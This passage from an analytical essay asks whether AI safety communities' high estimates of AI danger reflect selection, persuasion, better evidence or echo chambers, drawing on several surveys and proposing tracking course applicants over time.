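Selection fits the Harvard figures best. The audience's mean was 50.5 percent before anyone spoke, 34 points above the mean of the AI researchers in 2023, and the event added only about 6 points. The 34-point gap overstates the effect of selection, because some of it must come from the assumption about unimpeded companies, the fixed ranges and the years between the surveys. Earlier persuasion could also account for some of the gap, since most of the audience had already heard the arguments, but those who knew the arguments best did not start out with higher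 estimates.

Persuasion and better evidence explain the newcomers' shift equally well. Newcomers should move more than experts if they are hearing a good argument that the experts heard years ago, but also if a practiced speaker has won them over. People who can predict before the talk that they will leave more worried have reason to suspect persuasion. A second talk could help to distinguish the two explanations. If a skilled skeptic spoke to the same audience a week later and lowered the newcomers' estimates by 12 points, the first shift would mostly reflect who had spoken last.

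The echo-chamber charge is largely about discussion among like-minded people, which neither 2026 survey tested. The nearest test is the 2022 tournament, where experts who at first talked only to other experts showed no sign of strong polarization. But those experts came from several fields and talked online for a few months, while people in AI safety may work, live and socialize together for years.

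Summit respondents' estimates of the danger ranged from 5 to 95 percent, which also counts against strong conformity. People who had persuaded one another of a common view would be unlikely to differ so much. Respondents agreed more about timing, and half of their dates for artificial general intelligence fell between 2031 and 2036. That agreement could come from the same evidence about recent progress or from the same few widely read forecasts, but the survey had no question about which sources respondents relied on.

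Following people over time would be more informative than polling those who are already leaders. Organizers of introductory courses on AI safety could ask every applicant for an estimate before the first session and again a year later, including those who drop out. If the dropouts started with low estimates and the others barely changed theirs, selection would explain most of the difference. If those who stayed started with estimates similar to the dropouts' and then raised them, the organizers would still have to find out whether these participants had learned something or had only come to agree with their friends.
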